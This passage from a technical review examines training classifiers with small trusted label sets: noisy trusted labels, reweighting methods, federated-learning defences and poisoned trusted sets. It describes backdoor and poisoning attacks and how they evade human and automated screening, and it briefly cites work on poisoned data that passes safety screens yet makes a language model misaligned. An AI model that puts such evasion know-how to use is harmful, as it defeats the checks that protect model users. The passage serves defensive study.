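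Training deep networks directly with MAE is hard. In a standard classifier, its gradient with respect to the network's output scores is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 2p_y, twice the probability that the model gives to the label. A wrong label with a low probability therefore has little effect. But at the start of training with 100 classes, every label has a probability of about 1/100, so the gradient is only about a fiftieth of the cross-entropy one. Ghosh and Lan avoid much of this difficulty by training the classifier with cross-entropy and using MAE only to adjust Meta-Weight-Net's small weighting network.

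The theorem describes an average over possible label errors. For a batch of b trusted examples with gradients no longer than G, random errors add at most 2rG²/b to the variance of the trusted gradient. The accompanying convergence proof assumes new errors at every step. In practice, the trusted set keeps the same wrong labels throughout training, so averaging them out requires more trusted labels rather than more steps.

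### Why the proof fails for structured noise

Suppose that trucks become automobiles with probability ε and never become anything else. The expected trusted gradient for a truck is then

(1 − ε) ∇ℓ(truck, p) + ε ∇ℓ(automobile, p)

The second term does not cancel because it involves only one wrong class. Ghosh and Lan note that averaging over every class that trucks might have been confused with would cancel it, leaving a multiple of the clean gradient. But a dataset has only one such pattern of confusion.

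For MAE, the expected loss on a truck image that is labelled "automobile" with probability ε is 2 − 2(1 − ε) p_truck − 2ε p_automobile. With ε = 0.3, moving probability from "frog" to "truck" lowers the loss at 0.7 of the rate that clean labels would give. Moving it from "automobile" to "truck", which corrects the confusion that the trusted set is meant to fix, lowers the loss at only 0.4 of the clean rate. Moving it from "frog" to "automobile" also lowers the loss, although with clean labels it would leave the loss unchanged.

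If ε is below one half, a model that fully minimizes this loss still answers "truck". *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives the same limit for robust losses under structured noise. For errors that depend on the input, its proof also assumes that the best model has zero loss on clean data. These results concern the minimum of the loss, but reweighting takes many small steps. Under structured noise, a step can point in the wrong direction even if the minimum is in the right place.

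### The experiment with 1,000 trusted images

Ghosh and Lan trained three versions of Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 1,000 trusted images. One version had clean trusted labels and used cross-entropy as the meta-objective. The other two had noisy trusted labels, and one used cross-entropy while the other used MAE. The structured noise split each class's errors between two wrong classes. Ghosh and Lan averaged the results over five runs and took the figures for ordinary training from earlier experiments by Shu and colleagues.

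| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Clean trusted labels | Noisy trusted labels, cross-entropy | Noisy trusted labels, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 55.1% | 86.5% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.1% | 70.4% | 63.0% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.9% | 63.3% | 55.8% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% structured | 76.8% | 90.3% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% structured | 70.8% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 85.4% |
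| CIFAR-100, 40% structured | 43.0% | 57.4% | 56.5% | 57.4% |

Under uniform noise, the results are consistent with the theorem. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, wrong trusted labels lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points with cross-entropy but did not lower it with MAE. At 70% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, MAE beat cross-entropy by about 15 points. Under structured noise, MAE was worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, where 30% of each class was given a single wrong label, MAE with noisy trusted labels reached 88.7%, compared with 91.0% for clean ones.

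Meta-Weight-Net can tolerate wrong trusted labels relatively easily because it uses all 1,000 labels to fit one curve from loss to weight, so the other images dilute errors in any one group. A method that learns a separate weight for each pool example relies much more on the few trusted images that resemble that example. The experiment therefore does not show that such methods would tolerate wrong labels as well.

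The weights also differ greatly in a way that accuracy does not show. Ghosh and Lan used the AUC to measure how well the weights separated correct pool labels from wrong ones, where chance would give 0.5. They report the best value reached during training.

| Dataset and noise | Clean trusted labels | Noisy trusted labels, cross-entropy | Noisy trusted labels, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
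| CIFAR-10, 20% structured | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% structured | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% structured | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

On CIFAR-10 with 20% structured noise, noisy trusted labels with cross-entropy gave an AUC of 0.25. Even at its best, this version usually gave wrong labels more weight than correct ones. Yet its accuracy was 90.7%, slightly higher than with clean trusted labels.

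One explanation is that the AUC measures the order of the weights and ignores their size. If every correct label had a weight of 0.50 and every wrong one 0.51, the AUC would be zero, but training would be almost the same as with equal weights. Meta-Weight-Net sets the weight from the loss alone, and mislabelled examples usually have higher losses, so the AUC can fall below one half even if the weight rises only slightly with the loss. Ghosh and Lan found that most weights lay in a narrower range with MAE than with clean trusted labels, and suggest that this is why MAE's higher AUC did not improve accuracy. A narrow range would also explain why the reversed order did little harm.

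The cross-entropy objective gives one explanation for the upward slope. If the trusted set has the same noise as the pool, a model that filters out the wrong labels has a high loss on it. With 20% of labels split between two wrong classes, a model that copies these proportions has an expected trusted loss of 0.64. A model that gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other classes has a loss of about 1.37. Once the model becomes confident, giving more weight to high-loss examples can therefore lower the trusted loss. But the same argument applies to uniform noise, where the AUC was still 0.89, so it can't be the whole explanation.

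It also doesn't explain the gain over ordinary training, which reached only 76.8%, because nearly equal weights should give about the same result as no correction. The training settings may account for part of the gap, since Ghosh and Lan reran Meta-Weight-Net with a smaller learning rate but reused the older figures for ordinary training. Ordinary training is very sensitive to these settings. With 40% of the labels flipped on CIFAR-10, it reached 85.0% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 70.8% here. Ren and colleagues also found that random weights did almost as well as learned ones under uniform noise. Running the same network on the same schedule with every weight fixed at one half would show how much the learned weights contribute.

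The difference matters to anyone who uses the weights to clean a dataset. With an AUC of 0.25, deleting the pool examples with the lowest weights would remove a larger share of the correct labels than of the wrong ones, even though the trained model looks fine.

*CLID-MU* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison between clean and noisy trusted labels with cross-entropy, and added noise that depends on the image. With image-dependent noise at a rate of 40%, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.2% with clean trusted labels and 90.5% with noisy ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 71.2% with clean labels and 68.2% with noisy ones. These best results do not show how much accuracy fell later in training. Picking the best point by test accuracy also requires clean labels.

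### Correcting one half of the pool with the other

If the trusted labels may be noisy, they can come from the pool itself, which provides far more of them. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* describes a method that corrects labels in this way:

1. Train a network to extract features from the images without using any labels, and split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Fit a linear model to the features and labels of one half, and use it to predict the labels of the other half.
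3. Adjust the labels in the first half to bring the predictions closer to the noisy labels in the second.
4. Repeat with new random splits until the labels stop changing much. Then select examples whose labels agree with those of similar images, use them to improve the feature network, and start again.

The method replaces clean labels with two assumptions. The correct label must be the most common one in each class, and the errors must not depend on the individual image. Let Tᵢⱼ be the probability that an example of class i has the label j, and Fᵢⱼ the probability that a classifier predicts j for class i. The classifier's expected accuracy on the noisy labels is

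Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ

where P(i) is the share of examples in class i. The inner sum is an average of the values Tᵢⱼ, weighted by the classifier's predictions. It is largest when all the weight is on the biggest value, which is Tᵢᵢ by assumption. A perfect classifier therefore has the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) had already proved a similar result and used it to justify noisy validation sets.

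But the theorem doesn't rank imperfect classifiers. Suppose 60% of trucks are labelled "truck" and 40% are labelled "automobile". A classifier that mistakes 10% of trucks for frogs agrees with the labels on 54% of trucks. One that mistakes 20% of trucks for automobiles agrees with 56%, so it looks better despite making twice as many mistakes.

A noisy validation set also has to be large. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance that measured accuracy is off by a percentage point or more to 1.3% with 25,000 labels. With 1,000 labels, the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

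The method performs well even where the proof does not apply. It reached 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% structured noise. On the noisiest set of real human labels for the same images, where about 40% of the labels are wrong, it reached 95.4%, 2.2 points more than the best competing methods. On Clothing1M it reached 76.0%, compared with 75.8% for Meta Label Correction, which needs clean labels.

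Much of this accuracy comes from the feature network. On CIFAR-10 with 80% uniform noise, accuracy was 95.2% with label correction and 92.1% without it. On CIFAR-100, label correction helped more, raising accuracy from 63.1% to 72.1%.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared validation sets while holding the features fixed. Validating on half of the noisy pool (25,000 images) corrected labels about as well as validating on 1,500 to 3,000 clean images, and better than validating on the usual 1,000. The calculation for random errors gives a similar range. If each noisy label is worth (1 − r)² clean ones, where r is the noise rate, 25,000 noisy labels are worth about 6,250 clean ones at 50% noise and 1,000 at 80%. Noisy labels can therefore replace a small clean set, but it takes roughly ten of them to replace each clean label.

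Another way to avoid human labelling is to select pool examples that look correct and treat them as trusted. This can introduce bias because the selected examples may not represent the rest. On CIFAR-10 with 40% structured noise, correcting labels with a random noisy validation set left 93.0% of them correct. Using images whose labels matched those of their neighbours left 82.7% correct, and using low-loss images failed completely. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) also reports that performance fell sharply when a set selected by low loss was unbalanced. In a later test, the 1,000 selected images included 100 from each class.

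### When noisy accuracy picks the right model

Choosing between finished models, or deciding when to stop training, asks less of a noisy validation set than setting thousands of weights. For uniform noise, Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive an exact relation:

error on noisy labels = ε + (1 − εc/(c − 1)) × true error

The factor is the same as in the theorem for symmetric losses, because counting mistakes is a symmetric loss. *Label Noise* (2024) uses *immunity* to mean that minimizing the noisy error also minimizes the true error.

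Toner and Storkey also prove that the right choice is guaranteed for every dataset and every set of models only when the noise is uniform and the true class is more common than any other single class. In their counterexample, decision trees were trained on data with 42% of labels swapped between pairs of classes. The tree depth with the highest noisy accuracy was 18% less accurate on clean labels than the best depth.

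Neural networks did much better on the same data, with noisy and clean accuracy peaking at almost the same time. The researchers then compared early stopping with noisy and clean validation labels on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions. In 93% of these combinations, the noisy version was at least as good or the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This criterion is generous enough to include a case where noisy stopping averaged 53.9% and clean stopping 75.1%, because the noisy results varied so much that the ranges overlapped. Under structured noise on CIFAR-10, training to the end often beat both kinds of early stopping, so a tie between them did not mean either stopped training at a good point.

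The two versions diverged as soon as the correct label was no longer the most common one. This happened at an error rate of 33% on handwritten digits with structured noise, and at 90% on small pictures of clothing with uniform noise. Toner and Storkey acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why neural networks perform so well when error rates are below these limits. A network may learn the common pattern in each class first and the errors later, in which case noisy accuracy only has to show when that change happens.

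Choosing between different models is harder. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) compared the model that scored highest on noisy labels with the truly best model in each of 18 collections. The chosen model was always worse, by 1.0 to 15.9 percentage points. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) proposes reporting the accuracy at the epoch chosen with noisy labels next to the best accuracy over all epochs. This is a useful check because the difference shows how much accuracy was lost by choosing with noisy labels.

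### Methods that hardly use the validation labels

Some recent methods tolerate noisy validation labels because those labels have little influence. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) weights examples using only three adjustable parameters, α, β and δ, which control the weights of easy, hard and moderately difficult examples. It assumes *diagonally dominant* noise, meaning that each diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ in the table of label probabilities, T, is larger than every other entry in its row and column. The method raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.6% on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels wrong, and from 69.2% to 71.4% on Clothing1M.

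LiLAW's gain was 0.67 percentage points when all the validation labels were correct and 0.59 when 90% were wrong. After each training step, LiLAW freezes the model and changes its three parameters, α, β and δ, to lower the weighted loss on a validation batch. Because a loss is never negative, shrinking the weights lowers the weighted loss whatever the labels are. Moturu and colleagues show that α therefore always falls and β always rises. The labels affect how fast they move, and only δ can move in either direction. The similar gains are therefore not evidence that LiLAW gets good guidance from bad labels. Trusted labels matter much more in Meta-Weight-Net, which tests whether a change in the weights produces a better model.

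Hu and colleagues use a meta-objective that doesn't need labels. For each pair of images in a batch, their method calculates one similarity from the network's last hidden layer and another from its predicted class probabilities. The meta-objective measures the mismatch between the two. It relies on the *cluster assumption* that images with similar features usually belong to the same class. When a network memorizes a wrong label, it assigns different classes to images with similar features, and the mismatch grows. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several kinds of noise, the measure rose and fell with the model's loss on clean test labels.

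Wrong labels can't affect this objective directly, but those in the pool still affect what the network learns. If most front-on trucks in the pool have the label "automobile", the network may learn to represent them as automobiles in both layers. The two sets of similarities then match, so the objective doesn't reveal the wrong labels.

### Are gold labels unnecessary?

These results support a narrower claim, that clean labels are often unnecessary when the correct label is the most common one for every kind of input, the labelling errors are unrelated to the mistakes the model tends to make, and there are enough noisy labels for the remaining errors to average out. Ordinary photographs labelled by people seem to come close to meeting these conditions, judging by the 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors.

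Averages over a whole class or dataset do not establish that these conditions hold. According to Moturu and colleagues, Clothing1M violates LiLAW's assumption in at least two or three classes, yet overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points. Accuracy may have fallen in the classes that violate the assumption, and only per-class results could show whether it did.

Collecting more noisy labels doesn't resolve this either. Suppose that 60% of the labels in a group of similar photographs say "automobile" and 40% say "truck". The group may consist of automobiles with a 40% error rate or trucks with a 60% error rate. Both cases produce the same noisy labels, so no method can distinguish them from those labels alone, however many there are. Distinguishing them requires either an assumption about the errors or some correct labels from that group.

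Checking only the groups where labels disagree would miss the mistakes that all annotators make. If every annotator calls a truck seen from the front an automobile, the labels agree, and the group looks like one of the cleanest in the pool. The same can happen when the people who supply the gold labels make the same mistakes as the pool's annotators.

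## Poisoned trusted sets

An attacker can choose to corrupt the labels that do the most harm, which random mistakes rarely hit. The trusted set is a more efficient target than the pool. Changing 100 labels alters 0.2% of a pool of 50,000 training examples, but 10% of a trusted set of 1,000, which is used to set the weights of all 50,000.

### What an attacker might control

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy, while others want to change only certain predictions, often through a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. Accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal a backdoor, so researchers also report the *attack success rate*, the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

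An attacker might control the labels, the inputs or the choice of examples.

| What the attacker controls | Who might have this access | What a check of each example finds |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels | An annotator, or anyone who can edit the file | A label that does not match the picture |
| Trusted inputs | Anyone whose photographs enter the set | Often nothing, because the label is right |
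| Which items people verify | The person or program that chooses them | Nothing, because every example is genuine |

An attacker may not need access to the trusted set if its examples come from the pool. A random draw of 100 examples includes at least one poisoned example 63% of the time when 1% of the pool is poisoned, and 99.4% of the time when 5% is. Annotators who check the draw can correct wrong labels, but they may approve a photograph that the attacker has subtly altered.

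### How far a few examples can move the average

Each of 100 trusted examples contributes 1% of the average gradient ḡ if all the gradients have the same length. In the simplest case, the honest gradients all have length 1 and point the same way, while k of the m examples have gradients of length c that point the opposite way. The average is then

ḡ = [(m − k) − ck] / m

It changes sign when the tampered share k/m exceeds 1/(1 + c).

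| Tampered examples out of 100 | Average if c = 1 | Average if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 51 | −0.02 | −4.61 |

In a trusted set of 100 examples, an attacker can reverse the average gradient by tampering with ten, if the tampered gradients are ten times as long as the honest ones. If the method caps every gradient at the honest length, the attacker has to tamper with 51.

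A flipped label on an ordinary image can produce a gradient about ten times as long as a correct label would. With two classes and cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the output score is the predicted probability minus the label. Once the model gives the true class a probability of 91%, the gradient has length 0.09 for a correct label and 0.91 for a flipped one. A cap on gradient length therefore matters most late in training, since the two gradients are equally long at the start, when both classes have a probability of 50%.

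The length of the untampered gradients is unknown in practice, but the median length of all gradients from the trusted set is a reasonable substitute. As long as fewer than half of the examples have been tampered with, the median lies within the range of the untampered lengths.

The figure of 51 is optimistic because honest gradients do not all point the same way. Suppose each has length 1 but they partly cancel, so their average has length 0.2. To reverse that average, attackers whose gradients all oppose it need 17 of the 100 examples if their gradients are capped, and two if they are not. To reverse only the signal from a group of ten similar photographs, such as front-on trucks, an attacker needs six capped examples or one uncapped example.

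Gold Loss Correction limits how much any one trusted example can affect its matrix. If ten trusted examples are labelled "truck", each can contribute at most a tenth of the truck row, however badly the model fits it. The method also trains directly on the trusted examples, where there is no such limit.

### Measured damage

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when tampered examples enter a set that a method assumes is clean. They tested five methods that need a clean set: Meta-Weight-Net and four that detect or remove backdoors.

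| Method and what it does | Measure | Clean set | Tampered examples | Result with them | No defence or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | Poisoned images filtered out | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD, finds networks with backdoors | AUC | 0.999 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7% | 97.4% |
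| I-BAU, removes backdoors | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Meta-Weight-Net, reweights the pool | Test accuracy | 91.2% | 20 of 100 | 81.8% | 70.0% |

The paper's abstract describes a dramatic loss when less than 1% of the points are poisoned. Only the I-BAU test used less than 1%, although the detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%.

Meta-Weight-Net was much more tolerant of wrong trusted labels. With a fifth of them wrong, it kept more than half of its gain over ordinary training. But the wrong labels were random flips, like those in the pool, so the result applies more to careless annotators than to an attacker. The test also used only 100 trusted images, and a larger set averages out random errors better but not coordinated ones.

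Neural Cleanse and I-BAU add artificial triggers to some trusted images and retrain the model to classify them correctly anyway, so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. Retraining on a poisoned image in the trusted set teaches the model that link again. Zeng and colleagues suggest that I-BAU is more fragile because it adds triggers to fewer images, leaving fewer correctly labelled examples with triggers to outweigh the poisoned ones.

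The size of the detector's drop from 99.95% to 3.11% seems to depend on the setting. In a later experiment, Zeng and colleagues drew the 100 images at random from a dataset in which 5% were poisoned. About five of the 100 would be poisoned, yet the detector filtered out 44.9% of poisoned images from the same type of attack. That is no better than guessing, but far above 3.11%. With a clean set, the detector filtered out 89.3% in this experiment, compared with 99.95% in the earlier one.

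### Can people pick out the clean examples?

The obvious remedy is to have people inspect the trusted set. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. The researchers made 16 versions of a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 images poisoned by a different attack. Three annotators, who saw no other version, examined each one and decided whether each image was clean and matched its label.

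The annotators wrongly rejected 9.1% of the clean images. Their success at rejecting poisoned images depended on whether the attack had changed the label. The last column below is calculated from these error rates, assuming that annotators rejected clean images equally often under every attack.

| What the attack changed | Poisoned images that annotators approved | Poisoned share of approved images (10% before inspection) |
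|---|---|---|
| Label only (1 attack) | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Label and image (10 attacks) | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Image only (5 attacks) | over 86% | about 9.5% |

When the attack left the label intact, inspection barely helped. Trained annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images, and flagging a tenth of all images at random would miss 90%. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so comparing the picture with its label reveals no error.

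Inspection worked well against changed labels, but perhaps not well enough. About one in 100 approved images was still poisoned, and that proportion was enough to disable the detector. A remaining 1% would matter much less for reweighting, unless the missed examples all involved the same kind of input. Zeng and colleagues note that they tested people on only one dataset. Its images are only 32 pixels wide, and people may notice more or less in larger photographs.

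### Can software pick them out?

Zeng and colleagues also tested five automated tools that need no clean data. Each tool scores how unusual an image is, and the researchers used these scores to pick the 100 most ordinary-looking images in each class. In four attacks on CIFAR-10, no tool picked a completely clean set for the class under attack. The best set was 94% clean, compared with 90% for a random choice.

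Several results were worse than random selection. One tool compares each image with a reconstructed typical image of its class. It beat random selection when an attacker had relabelled cats as dogs, with 93.3% of its picks clean compared with 83.3%. But under an attack that altered only the pictures, every image it picked from the attacked class was poisoned. A random draw keeps the poison at about its original rate, while a tool that mistakes poisoned images for typical ones can fill the trusted set with them.

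*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) had earlier pointed to the same weakness. It showed that coordinated poison can get past common anomaly filters. In one case, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%.

### Sifting out a clean subset

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, looks for a clean subset without judging images one at a time. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean examples has a high loss on poisoned ones. The method therefore searches for the division of the dataset into two parts that gives the highest loss when a model trains on one part and is tested on the other. If wᵢ is close to one for examples in the training part and close to zero for the rest, the problem is:

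Inner level: θ̂(w) = the θ that minimizes Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Outer level: choose w between 0 and 1 to maximize Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ) ℓᵢ(θ̂(w))

The inner level is the same as in reweighting. The outer level uses the low-weight part of the pool in place of a trusted set, and it maximizes the loss there. In practice, the method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight equal to one.
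2. In a second pass, train a weighting network like the one in Meta-Weight-Net, while continuing to train the main network on the weighted data.
3. Repeat the first two steps to get five pairs of networks. Give each pair a copy of the dataset with every image randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred, and average the five weights for each image.
4. Select the images with the highest average weights in each class.

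A model trained on poisoned examples would also have a high loss on clean ones, so a high loss alone does not identify the clean part. Meta-Sift assumes clean examples are the majority in every class. It starts with all the examples in the training part and stops early so that most remain there.

Zeng and colleagues used the method to select 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under 12 attacks, with three runs of each. None of the selected images was poisoned, even when they raised the share of poisoned examples to about 40%. At 50%, where clean examples are no longer the majority, the method failed, and between about 12% and 32% of the images it selected from the attacked classes were poisoned, depending on the attack. It also selected clean sets from traffic signs, photographs of faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

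The sifted images worked about as well as a set known to be clean. On the traffic signs, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate from 97.4% to 10.7% with the sifted set and to 12.6% with a clean one. With a set drawn at random from the poisoned data, the rate was still 96.6%. Meta-Weight-Net also reached similar accuracy with sifted and clean images.

Even if most examples in each class are clean, an attacker could control most of the front-on trucks while leaving 95% of the truck class untouched. The 12 attacks do not appear to include this case. The method also favours images whose weights stay high after cropping and blurring, which are probably the typical ones. A trusted set of typical images has few examples near class boundaries, where they are most useful for reweighting.

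Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly how the method works and disguised their poisoned images to evade it. The 1,000 selected images still contained no poison. However, the disguise weakened some of the attacks. The success rate of one of the three fell from 100% to less than 10%, so keeping its images out matters less. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question whether an attacker can evade the method and still do serious damage.

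The method can also select only a limited number of clean images. On the traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 images, a tenth of the dataset, before it included any with flipped labels. For an attack that left the labels intact, the method's precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 images. Subsets of these sizes are large enough to serve as a trusted set but too small to train a good model directly.

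### A trusted set in federated learning

Federated learning is a second test of how much a small trusted set can do and how it fails. Many devices, called clients, each train a shared model on their own data and send the resulting parameter changes to a server, which averages them. The server never sees the data, so malicious clients can send any update they like.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a trusted set of 100 examples, which they call the root dataset. In each round, the server computes its own update g₀ from these examples and compares it with the update gᵢ of each client:

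trust score of client i = max(0, cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀)

It then rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and averages the updates, weighted by trust score. This is close to the look-ahead rule, with clients in place of pool examples. The main difference is the rescaling, which prevents any client from gaining influence by sending a very long update.

The method worked well with a clean and representative root dataset. In a test on handwritten digits with 20% of clients malicious, its error rate was at most 6% under every attack. Plain averaging had 4% error without an attack and 28% under the worst one. Training on the 100 root examples alone gave 21% error, so the clients' data still helped. Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 were enough and more helped only slightly.

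Further experiments tested the method with parts removed. Under an attack that used greatly enlarged updates, removing the rescaling raised the error rate from 5% to 94%. Shortening only the updates longer than the server's own kept it at 6%, so a simple cap gave nearly all the protection. Allowing negative trust scores led to an error rate of 28% even when nobody attacked.

Control over which examples enter the root dataset can affect error rates even when every example is genuine and correctly labelled. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the dataset from a single class. The table gives the error rates, including those under an attack designed specifically against FLTrust. With ten classes, random guessing has an error rate of 90%.

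| Share of root examples from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate imbalance did little harm by itself but made the attack on CIFAR-10 much more effective. At 60%, the model looked almost normal without an attack but misclassified two thirds of the images under attack. At 80%, training on CIFAR-10 failed even with no malicious clients. Someone could therefore damage the system by choosing which examples to verify, without falsifying anything. The experiment tested only a surplus of one class. A set that is balanced by class but leaves out certain kinds of image would be harder to notice.

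Cao and colleagues did not test FLTrust with a tampered root dataset, and they acknowledge that it may not withstand one. They name data from the Internet and an attacker inside the organization as possible sources of tampering. FLTrust caps the influence of clients but not of root examples, even though g₀ determines both which direction is trusted and the length of every update.

### What screening can miss

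Two papers show limits to what checks on data can establish. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a small language model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers do not want. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples that have little effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting examples.

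Neither study used a trusted set to correct a pool. Still, their results suggest that approving the trusted set and the pool separately is not enough. Correction changes how much each pool example counts, which creates a new mixture, so the model trained with the final example weights needs to be tested too.

### Provenance and independent checks

Since an altered image can look normal, it helps to record the source of each trusted example, who labelled it, and which person or program chose it. Cao and colleagues recommend that an organization ask its own employees to create and label the trusted examples, which is practical when only 100 are needed. This keeps out poisoned data from the Internet, but a dishonest employee could still poison the set.

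The choice of examples needs the same care as the labels. Drawing examples at random from each class, using a repeatable procedure, leaves little room for manipulation. Methods that select the most informative examples offer less protection because their choices depend on what is in the pool, so anyone who contributes to it has some influence over which examples people verify.

Cao and colleagues also suggest, as future work, dividing the trusted set into levels of trust. For instance, a user might have 20 examples made in-house and 80 bought from a supplier. If each in-house example counts four times as much as a bought one, the two groups have equal influence.

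Using several independent annotators helps catch poisoned images whose labels have been changed. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, one annotator approved 10.8% of the images whose label and picture had both been changed. If three annotators made independent mistakes and the user kept only images that all three approved, 0.13% of these poisoned images would get through, and about one in 5,000 of the kept images would be poisoned. The user would also lose a quarter of the clean images. Annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because some altered images are harder to spot than others. If an attack left the labels intact, all three annotators would still approve about 64% of the poisoned images.

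An independent model can check for signs of poisoning that people miss. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text, to check the labels in a poisoned dataset. Their method discards images whose labels are improbable according to CLIP, as well as images that the suspect model learns unusually quickly. Fast learning is typical of altered images with correct labels, because the trigger is easy to learn. By default, the method keeps about 70% of the dataset as supposedly clean.

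Xu and colleagues gave the selected images to four defences that normally need clean data. Against attacks with a fixed trigger, these images usually worked at least as well as a clean set containing 5% of the training data. With one defence, the attack success rate fell from 51.1% using the clean set to 1.4% using the selected images. With I-BAU, however, it rose from 16.5% to 25.7%. The selected set was about 14 times as large as the clean set, which may account for much of the improvement.

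The outside model does not have to be very accurate. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's output until it classified only 11.6% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, and their complete defence still removed backdoors. It also worked when CLIP itself contained a backdoor, though they tested this with only one simple trigger. It failed against one of three attacks on photographs of house numbers, where CLIP's accuracy was 13.4% and guessing would give 10%. An outside model is therefore useful only if it is clearly more accurate than guessing on the task, which a user can measure on a few examples of known origin.

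### Caps and leave-out tests

A reweighting method can easily cap the length of each trusted example's gradient. At each step, it computes these gradients separately and shortens any longer than the median. Using mean absolute error as the meta-objective has a similar effect, because it gives unlikely labels small gradients.

Both approaches also reduce the influence of correctly labelled examples that are hard for the model, such as photographs of a rare garment. Using a separate median for each class would lessen this problem, but an attacker could more easily manipulate the median of a class with only a few trusted examples.

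A cap limits how much any one example can do. A leave-out test instead looks for a group of examples that does too much:

1. Divide the trusted set by source, for example by annotator, supplier or date of collection.
2. Run the correction once with all the parts, and once without each part in turn.
3. Compare the pool weights and the model's predictions. If leaving out one part changes them much more than leaving out the others, inspect that part.

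Suppose ten annotators each label ten of 100 examples, and one of them tampers with all ten of theirs. If the tampered examples have gradients ten times as long as the honest ones, the average is −0.10. Removing the dishonest annotator's examples raises it to +1.00, while removing any other annotator's lowers it to −0.22, so the test identifies the dishonest annotator. If each annotator's ten examples instead include one tampered example, the average stays at −0.10 whichever annotator's examples are removed, and the test doesn't locate the tampering. Dividing the trusted set at random tends to spread the tampered examples in this way, so the test depends on good records of where each example came from.

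Ten parts require eleven runs of a method that is already slow. A quicker version uses one run and a few saved copies of the model. Because ḡ is an average, the user can compute it for each saved copy with any part left out, then count how many pool examples would gain weight instead of losing it. This measures only the immediate effect on the weights, not the effects that build up over thousands of steps.

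A large change does not prove tampering. If one annotator labelled all the trusted photographs of knitted dresses, leaving out that annotator's labels will change the weights of every knitted dress in the pool, even if all the labels are right. The user has to collect more photographs of knitted dresses from another source before the test can distinguish an honest annotator from a dishonest one.

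## What a few trusted examples can guarantee

Independent annotators, gradient caps and leave-out tests reduce the risk of a bad correction, but none has a proven guarantee. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) worked out what a method can guarantee when nothing is known about the bad part of the pool. In their *semi-verified model*, a fraction α of the n pool examples is genuine, meaning drawn from the distribution the user cares about. The rest can be anything, including fakes that an attacker tailors to the genuine examples, and nothing marks which are which. The user also has a trusted set of m verified examples from the right distribution, and wants m to be as small as possible.

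### Why a half-corrupt pool has no single answer

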